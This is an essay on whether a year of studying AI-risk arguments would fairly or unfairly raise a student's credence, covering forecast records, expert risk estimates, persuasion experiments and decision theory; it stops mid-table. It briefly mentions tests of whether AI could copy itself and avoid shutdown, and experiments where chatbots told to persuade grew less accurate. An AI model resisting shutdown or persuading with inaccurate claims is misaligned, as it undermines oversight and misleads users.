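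The student may still learn a good deal from reading, including how current systems behave in tests. Carlsmith's first reason applies to that learning, because the student's later self will have more data. It applies much less to confidence gained from hearing the same argument from ten people instead of one.

Even fear caused by a new system can be hard to interpret. If your estimate of AI risk would rise to 50 percent on seeing *any* frighteningly capable system, harmless or not, then your reaction is evidence only that the system is very capable, a possibility you could have considered beforehand. Whether 50 percent is the right response depends on how often such capable systems would be dangerous. Judging that requires the arguments the student plans to study, so predicting the fear can't replace studying them.

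Fear can also become more vivid without any new evidence. A few months before writing the essay, Carlsmith had a nightmare about the launch of an AI that wrote everyone in the room an impossibly well-informed personal message. In the dream he thought, "it's just like they said." His reactions to new systems may also owe something to the people around him. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where colleagues discussed how AI might kill everyone, and he spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, before joining the AI company Anthropic in late 2025. However, he says that his gut remained skeptical for years while he worked among these people.

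In September 2026 many people became alarmed about AI because of what others had said. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. A week later, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which most Americans saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity.

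People who already knew what researchers thought learned little from this. For everyone else it was evidence, but its strength depends on what the researchers' figures are based on. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the figures, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, also says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A student who expects a community to influence them can ask its members now what they believe and why, and decide how much weight to give the answers before spending a year with them.

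### Forecasts of progress since 2023

Carlsmith criticizes people who could see the progress coming, but most forecasters did not foresee it. AI Impacts, the research group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, reports that the expected time until AI reaches human-level performance fell by one to five decades in the fourteen months between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Even after this drop, the researchers' median estimate was a 50 percent chance of such AI by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

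In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of results. Several of the forecasts come from a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). Todd joined the panel in August 2025. One forecast concerns difficult unsolved mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward.

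| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
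| AI solves an unsolved problem like the Millennium problems | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two test-score forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid takeoff, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted. But Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

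These results make it harder to accuse people of inconsistency for becoming more worried since 2023. Todd gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. Someone who put AI risk at 5 percent and gave progress this fast a one-in-ten chance could consistently raise their estimate to as much as 50 percent on seeing it, provided they would have dropped to zero otherwise. Carlsmith's criticism still applies to people who say progress went as they expected but are much more frightened by it.

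### Estimates of risk since 2023

Published estimates of AI risk don't show a clear trend, partly because the people who gave them were answering different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes a mean of 16.2 percent from AI researchers in 2023, on a question that set no deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4 percent from a 2023 survey for extinction within 100 years. It also lists figures for well-known individuals, from below 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Yampolskiy, with Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, at 46 percent. It warns that people use "doom" for several outcomes.

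The list puts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. That is the top of the earlier range, but the phrase could include outcomes much milder than extinction. Hubinger's figure a year later was lower, but it covered only ten years and a much worse outcome. Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* reports that he also considered the current risk low, so his view resembles the boat passenger's, with most of the danger still ahead.

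Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The word "now" suggests that he had become more worried about the near future, though he may have expected the same total risk all along and thought it was further away.

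Larger groups of experts have also expressed concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, though a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could reasonably favor this whether they put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or 50 percent.

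Testing Carlsmith's prediction properly would require asking the same people the same question about AI risk before and after a new system appeared, and asking them beforehand how capable they expected it to be. Someone who became more worried even though the system was no better than they had expected would fit his prediction. The published figures seldom include this information.

### Why faster progress need not mean greater risk

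People who underestimated progress may have been right about the risk. The probability of a catastrophe by a given date depends on how likely someone is to build dangerous systems by then and on how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe. Forecasting records are mostly evidence about the first probability. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent rises to about 8 percent if the systems are certain to exist by 2070, but it returns to near 5 percent if one also judges them one-third less dangerous. When a question has no deadline, faster progress may bring the danger forward without making it more likely.

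Fast progress could make AI systems more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research, but capable AI can also help with that research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how quickly developers should advance AI, cites Amodei's argument that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The paper also separates the danger of training a more powerful model, which depends on how far capabilities advance regardless of speed, from the danger of models already in use, which grows over time as they get more chances to act against their developers' intentions.

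A year of watching AI progress can even make someone more hopeful. In *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum writer revisited each part of an earlier estimate. The writer remained very pessimistic about current methods for giving AI the right goals, but was more optimistic that developers would catch a rogue system in time, because the dangers now seemed more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. Such changes depend on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, which a score of 94 percent on a mathematics test does not measure.

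## Experiments on whether study changes views of AI risk

Several researchers have asked people about AI risk before and after they studied it for anywhere from a few minutes to several months. The results provide evidence about whether study converts people at all. A few also provide some evidence about whether the arguments that persuade people tend to be right.

### The persuasion tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them superforecasters and others experts on particular dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament had four stages and encouraged people to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a reason to persuade each other, but only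 of things that were true.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group changed the other's views much.

Some critics blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. One participant on the worried side admitted to being a poor advocate. After so much time on LessWrong, this person had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and had not prepared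 a reply to them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three well-known tests, while superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 percent.

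On these three questions, superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved toward the experts' views, but months of discussion did not persuade them to. People can therefore remain unpersuaded by a view that is closer to the truth than their own. The superforecasters were not being unreasonable, though, since their overall record was as good as the experts'. The tests also measured how capable AI would become rather than how dangerous, and nobody can yet score the forecasts about extinction.

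### Eight weeks of argument

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether the critics were right. It recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The institute found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

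Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute asked the skeptics to begin by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarize the other's view.

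Before and after all this, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 2% |
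| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 55% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly and their mean fell. Five of them raised their estimates because of something they had learned or thought about, and four lowered theirs. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. The skeptics' arguments may not have caused all of these changes, because three of the six attributed theirs to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so it is unclear how much participants would have changed their estimates anyway.

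If conversion means reaching an estimate of 10 percent, none of the 11 skeptics converted. The sample is so small that even if each of them had had a 24 percent chance of converting, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance that none would. They had also already been through the tournament and finished it with estimates below 1 percent, so their resistance is weak evidence about someone who is hearing the arguments for the first time.

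Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could describe the other's case well. For example, both groups named the difficulty of killing everyone as one of the skeptics' main points, and the difficulty of giving AI the right goals as one of the main reasons for concern. Some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach, and someone planning a year of study may be hoping for that.

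### What each side thought would change its mind

The project also asked participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For each question, they gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and what their estimate of the risk would be in that case. The averaging rule determines what their estimate should be if the answer is no. Suppose a skeptic at 1 percent sees a 20 percent chance of a yes, which would raise their estimate to 3.37 percent. A no must then lower it to about 0.41 percent, because 0.20 × 3.37 + 0.80 × 0.41 is about 1. At least half the participants on each side found a question roughly this informative to them.

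One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and concerned participants would be reassured if it was no. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

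This is partly because the skeptics' estimates were so low. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would be inconsistent to think there's more than a 10 percent chance that they'll later put it above 1 percent.

The two sides also looked for different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about questions on research into giving AI the right goals, while the skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's near-term effects on the economy, or from progress in many of its abilities. The skeptics already saw a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the concerned participants saw an 88 percent chance. So a skeptic could find AI improving much faster than predicted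 and still see little reason to change their view of the risk.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about standards of evidence. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These differences remained after 80 hours of reading and discussion, so the project gives little support to the idea that exposure to the arguments is enough to change how people weigh them.

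Participants expected their own side to influence them. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably treat such a change as a sign that important new information had emerged, though they could also just be following their peers. Either way, someone who spends a year making new friends in AI safety will change whose opinions they respond to.

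The student who expects a year of study to raise their credence from 0.05 to 0.40 can't assume that study normally has this effect. (Their credence is in the soundness of an argument, not in a catastrophe by 2100, so the figures aren't directly comparable.) They may have good reasons to expect a larger change than the skeptics experienced, such as knowing less to begin with. But the project had moderators and equal numbers on both sides. If the student's year will have neither, some of the change they expect may come from that imbalance.

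### A few minutes of reading

Newcomers do change their views more easily, though not always in the direction the presenter intends. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Americans estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments were equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, a split between the two at least this uneven would still occur about one time in fifteen.

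In smaller polls, the page also listed counterarguments. Of the 40 people who responded, 7 raised their estimate, 21 lowered it and 12 didn't change it. The share who became more worried, 17.5 percent, was close to the main poll's, but the share who became less worried was more than three times the main poll's. The pollsters did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed. One reader suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which might reverse the result again. A reading list's effect on a beginner may therefore depend on which side's arguments come last.

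One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The poll introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It did worse than eight of the ten real arguments at raising people's estimates, so the content made some difference to readers. But they rated it more compelling than eight of the ten. Neither ranking is reliable with only about 45 people per argument, but the ratings provide no evidence that people could recognize a relevant argument.

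The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It mentioned experts who put the probability of extinction at around 5 percent, while the median participant put it at 11 percent. A commenter suggested that people had moved toward the experts' lower figure. If so, they were responding sensibly, and the argument failed only to make them more worried.

How researchers measure a change also matters. In a pilot study, Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts arguing that AI was risky, each about three minutes long, and then asked how it had affected their concern. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, about four times the share who raised their estimate in the main AI Impacts poll. Wilson's texts may have been better, but asking people how a text affected them also invites them to report an effect. The study had no earlier estimates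 for comparison and no group that read a neutral text, and 20 of the 100 participants were friends and family. A story about gradually losing control of AI raised concern the most and an explanation of why AI systems might adopt dangerous subgoals the least, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard audience that was already so worried before the event also answered a survey afterward. At the hour-long event in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose from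 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people least familiar with the topic changed their views the most. The talk may have taught them something that others already knew, or they may have been easier to sway because they didn't know the counterarguments. The survey can't separate these explanations. The people who knew only a little also gained the most confidence in their answers, and the gain was large for a one-hour talk by one speaker.

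Another 40 people answered the survey before the event but not after it. To cancel out the average rise among the 89, these 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each, which seems unlikely. A larger problem is that everyone who answered afterward had just spent an hour listening to Soares, and some may have felt pressure to agree. There was no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

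Kestin raised serious objections during the event, including the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, whereas they mostly fell among people who read counterarguments in the AI Impacts polls. This may be because Soares was there to answer the objections, but the audiences were so different that this is only a guess.

### Courses and the people who leave them

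A course of several months would be a better model of the student's year, but the organizers of AI safety courses with published reviews have not measured how much participants' credences change. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones 2024) reviews a course by BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. Sixty-seven percent of participants attended the eighth session, and 50 percent submitted a final project.

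Dropouts on this scale can make the overall conversion rate very uncertain. Suppose 100 people begin such a course, 50 submit a project, and 40 of those 50 accept the main argument for AI risk. The conversion rate is 80 percent among those who finish, but among all who began it could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent, depending on what the other 50 think.

Jones also thinks that participants learned the technical material very well but often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. This suggests that people can learn a lot about AI safety without coming to share their teachers' concern. BlueDot wants graduates who are motivated to work on the problem, and it planned to revise the session that had left some of them unmoved. Changes like this could raise the conversion rate whether or not the argument for AI risk is sound.

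Harvard's first course on AI safety, in the fall of 2025, was more selective. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, reports that 274 people filled out an interest form. The staff chose among applicants partly by their interest and partly by how well they reproduced a published experiment. Of 69 students who later received a feedback form, 21 returned it. Some said that their overall position had not changed radically but that they felt better informed. Readers can't tell how common this response was, because the teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarize the replies and the summary doesn't give numbers. Many of De Cruz's philosophers of religion said something similar about their own studies.

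### Persuasive chatbots

The best-controlled evidence comes from experiments on politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 AI models, which they had told to argue for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation.

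The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most capable models typically moved people by about 10 points. Talking with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. If studying AI risk affects people in a similar way, a survey taken on the last day of study will overstate how many have been lastingly converted.

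Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make the models more persuasive. One method generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent whichever a second model predicted would be most convincing. For open models, which the researchers could modify freely, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction they tried, including instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

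The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A series of specific facts usually suggests that a speaker knows the subject, but the models that were best at convincing people with facts were also more likely to get them wrong.

This matters to students who use an AI system to learn about AI risk, especially those who ask it for the most convincing case it can make. Someone persuaded by a case built this way has learned less about whether it is true than they may think. The researchers told these models to persuade, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary AI tutor behaves like this. But a user can't easily tell how persuasive a model's training has made it. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because their developer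 had trained them differently in the later stages.

These experiments show that a conversation can move people toward a position that someone else chose for an experiment. A student who can be moved in the same way would have a substantial chance of converting even if the argument were unsound. The experiments do not, however, show how people respond to arguments about AI risk, a subject on which many have no settled opinion and few can check the claims.

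### Which conversion rate the studies measure

The student needs two conversion rates, which are how often study would convert people if the argument for AI risk were sound and how often it would if the argument were unsound. Since the argument is one or the other, experiments on it can estimate only one of these rates, and we can't tell from the results which one it is.

Suppose an experiment followed every beginner who started a year of study, including those who dropped out, and found that 60 percent were converted. Repeating the experiment with more people would make that figure more precise but would leave the likelihood ratio as uncertain as before.

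Researchers can only estimate the missing rate by using claims whose truth is already known. They could give people equally well-written texts about scientific claims that later proved right and others that later proved wrong, without saying which were which, and compare how many of each people came to accept. The decoy argument about music and the tournament's questions about test scores are small steps toward such a test, though responses to settled claims may be a poor guide to how people respond to arguments about AI risk.

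## Deciding whether to undertake a study that may distort judgment

A student who has estimated how far a year of study would mislead them still has to decide whether to begin it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem that seems to favor beginning. If evidence is free, getting it before you decide never lowers the expected value of your decision, and raises it if the evidence might lead you to choose better. For example, it is better to check the forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella, provided this doesn't take too long (Pettigrew 2024, *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea earlier, in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

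### Good's theorem

Suppose the student, whose credence in the argument for AI risk is 0.05, is considering leaving their job to work on AI safety. Leaving would mean giving up 20 units of whatever they value. The new work would be worth 100 units if the argument is sound and nothing if it isn't, so they would gain 80 or lose 20. Leaving is worthwhile only if their credence is above 0.20. At 0.05, its expected value is 0.05 × 80 − 0.95 × 20 = −15, so they should stay.

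Now suppose they can first study the argument without giving anything up. The study has an 80 percent chance of persuading them if the argument is sound and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. The table divides the expected value of each option between the two possible results.

| Option | Study persuades them | Study doesn't persuade them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 1.3 | −16.3 | −15 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

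The figure of 1.3, for example, is 0.05 × 0.80 × 80 − 0.95 × 0.10 × 20. A student who decides now must choose a whole row, and the better row is worth 0. A student who studies first can choose the better option in each column, moving if persuaded and staying otherwise, for a total of 1.3 + 0 = 1.3.

The general proof works the same way. Someone who waits for the evidence can always choose the option they would have chosen without it, so picking the best entry in each column can't do worse than picking the best row.

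In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that this proof assumes that getting the evidence doesn't change the options or their results. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. A year of study can also change the options, if the job will be gone by the end of it. The year usually has other drawbacks too. If these amounted to more than 1.3 units, the student would do better to skip the year even if it were certain not to mislead them.

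The proof also assumes that you are certain you will conditionalize on the evidence and then choose the best option. Skyrms describes two people who have no reason to welcome free evidence. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a brain worm that will make the prisoner conditionalize on the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals. The other updates correctly and then compulsively picks the worst option.

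### A biased later self

The student could be in this position without a brain worm. Suppose the study would persuade them 60 percent of the time even if the argument were unsound. Being persuaded would then support a credence of only about 0.066. A student who knew this and updated accordingly would stay in their job whether or not they were persuaded, so the study would have no value but, as the theorem implies, would do no harm.

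But this student expects to end at 0.40 if persuaded, and to move. The expected value of studying is therefore

0.05 × 0.80 × 80 − 0.95 × 0.60 × 20 = 3.2 − 11.4 = −8.2

They should give up as much as 8.2 units to avoid the year of study, even though it is free. At the end of the year they would disagree, because their credence would then be 0.40, which would make moving seem worth 0.40 × 80 − 0.60 × 20 = 20 units.

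A study can leave someone overconfident and still be worth doing. With persuasion rates of 80 and 10 percent, the student's overconfidence wouldn't change their choice, so the study would be worth 1.3 units. If moving cost 35 units instead of 20, overconfidence would change their choice, because they would move with a credence of 0.40 when being persuaded justified only 0.30. The study would then have an expected value of about −0.7 units.

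Some philosophers doubt the theorem even for people who update well. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz considers its conclusion plainly false in general and examines what the proof presupposes. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and think that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. That advice suits the student well, because a study that persuades them equally often whether or not the argument is sound would make their choice of job depend on the study but not on the argument's soundness.

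### The link to the reflection principle

Good's proof, like the derivation of reflection from conditionalization, starts from a list of possible findings. Skyrms shows that the list is unnecessary if you satisfy a form of the reflection principle for all the relevant claims together. Good's result then holds even if you have no idea what you will learn, or only plan to sit and think.

This follows from how the value of the job choice depends on the student's credence. Below 0.20 the student stays, so the choice is worth 0. Above 0.20 it is worth 100 times the credence, minus 20. The graph of this value is flat and then rises at a constant rate, so a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. Therefore, if the student's possible later credences average to the present one, the average value of choosing later is at least the value of choosing now.

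These values are the later self's estimates, however, and the student needs the reflection principle to accept them today. The averaging rule would not be enough, because people who take Maher's coin-guessing drug satisfy it but will later accept bets that lose them money on average.

The philosopher Simon Huttegger argues in the other direction. In a talk, *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge* (Huttegger 2014), he postulates that a genuine learning experience can't foreseeably lead you to make worse decisions than you could have made already, and derives the reflection principle from this. So if you violate the principle, there is some decision you would rather make before your change of mind than after it. That decision may have to be contrived, such as whether to take a bet someone will offer you only if you reach a particular credence. A real decision,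 like the student's choice of job at a cost of 20 units, may be unaffected.

Huttegger (*In Defense of Reflection*, 2013) agrees with van Fraassen that if you violate the reflection principle, you don't regard the coming change in your beliefs as rational, but adds that this doesn't determine how you should respond. It may be sensible to accept a small lapse because avoiding it would be too burdensome. For example, nobody keeps perfect records of their dinners just to avoid violating the principle. Similarly, a student who expects a course to leave them slightly overconfident can take it for everything else they will learn.

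### Foregone conclusions

A person might hope to bias their own beliefs without making any such mistake, by choosing which evidence to look for. In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether someone who conditionalizes can design an experiment that is certain to raise their credence in a hypothesis. Under the usual rules of probability, they can't, because the student's possible later credences can't all be above 0.05 and still average 0.05. (The exceptions involve infinitely many possibilities and a weaker rule for adding up their probabilities.)

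Choosing when to stop collecting evidence does not get around this. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased toward heads, and tosses it until heads are ahead. They are sure to get there eventually, but the result does not always favor bias. If a biased coin would land heads 60 percent of the time, stopping after a single toss of heads raises the odds of bias by a factor of only 1.2. If they stop after 50 heads and 49 tails, the result is about six times as probable with a fair coin.

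Similarly, a student with a credence of 0.05 could resolve to read until the evidence raised it to 0.90 and then stop. If they conditionalize, their chance of ever reaching 0.90 is at most 0.05 / 0.90, or about one in eighteen.

Salow's main example is someone who wants to believe that their colleagues like them, whether or not it's true. They could talk only to people likely to be kind. The philosopher Derek Parfit had similarly suggested that a person who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that knowing about the bias cancels it. A juror who has heard only the prosecution knew all along that it would present incriminating facts. If these are about as damaging as the juror expected, they are no reason to think the defendant guilty, and a weak case is evidence of innocence. Compliments also mean less when you have sought them, and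 getting none hurts more.

A student who reads only advocates of AI risk should therefore become more worried only if the case is stronger than they expected, and they can't expect that in advance. Salow concedes that many people do become more confident after reading one-sided books. But this happens because they don't account for how the evidence was selected.

Salow defines inquiry by the evidence it produces, not by the beliefs that result, and so sets aside several effective ways of influencing your own beliefs. You could print the case for one side on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans, or change your standards of evidence. You could also ask a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular, and rely on forgetting that you asked.

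Dorst's word task raises a harder problem, because it seems to show that people can foresee a shift in their beliefs without any of these mistakes. Salow argues that we should reject theories that allow such a shift. Some philosophers think that seeing a red wall gives you conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall under a red light gives you no evidence either way, because you can't tell that anything is wrong. On this view, you could ask a friend to paint a wall red if you are popular and to shine a red light on a white wall if you aren't. Looking at the wall could then give you evidence that you are popular, but never evidence that you aren't. Salow finds this absurd, and concludes that you must always be able to tell from your evidence what your evidence is.

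If the student expects a year of study to convince them that the argument is sound, whether or not it is, they can't attribute the expected rise in their credence to what they will discover. Something is wrong with the study, their forecast, or their low initial credence.

### Refusing to follow the argument

One response is to avoid being persuaded at all, which the blogger Scott Alexander defends for some subjects in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different history of the ancient world and found it obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. This stopped only when he read other eccentric historians, who were almost as convincing. Their theories contradicted Velikovsky's and one another's, so most of them had to be wrong.

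Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and should accept what professors of archaeology believe. If false arguments seem as convincing to you as true ones, being convinced is no reason to change your credence. He trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects, but he thinks most people should be wary of following arguments to strange conclusions, because a clever enough speaker could talk them into anything.

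His reading also let him estimate how often unsound arguments persuade him, which the student of AI risk cannot do. If you are convinced by each of five mutually incompatible theories, at least four of the arguments that convinced you are unsound.

Alexander acknowledges that the policy has a serious drawback. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is false. The policy excludes sound arguments along with false alarms, so if the argument for AI risk is sound, a student who refuses to consider it will miss the 80 units they could have gained by moving.

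The policy works best when there is a reliable consensus to defer to and time to wait for it. Alexander praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated them and combined the results. Experts don't agree about AI risk the way archaeologists agree about Velikovsky, and if the danger is close, waiting for them to agree could take too long.

Alexander also goes further than his reasoning supports when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that an unorthodox theory of the Bronze Age was right. Being unable to judge an argument only gives you a reason to keep your earlier credence, which for the student is 0.05. Someone who has read nothing about AI risk but gives the argument a 5 percent chance of being right should already favor any precaution that would be worthwhile if the chance were 4 percent.

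### A warning about bias

Instead of refusing, many people would settle for a milder precaution, such as a warning to be on their guard. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such a warning in the United States in December 2025 and January 2026. Each of the 2,144 participants held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

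Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources sympathetic to the party they opposed. A stronger warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 with the strong one. The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40), and the lighter one reduced it by 23 percent. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent with the strong warning.

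People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, so they didn't simply stop listening. But if the economists are right, the people warned ended up further from the truth because of their vigilance. Their vigilance also had little to do with ChatGPT's real slant, since Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model, and the effect didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

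The experiment doesn't show whether a warning protects people from false claims, because ChatGPT never argued for one. Suppose a warning weakens sound and unsound persuasion equally. In the student's choice of job, let *s* be the chance that the study persuades them if the argument is sound, and *u* the chance if it is unsound. If the student moves whenever persuaded, the study's expected value is 0.05 × *s* × 80 − 0.95 × *u* × 20, or 4*s* − 19*u*.

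| Approach | *s* | *u* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
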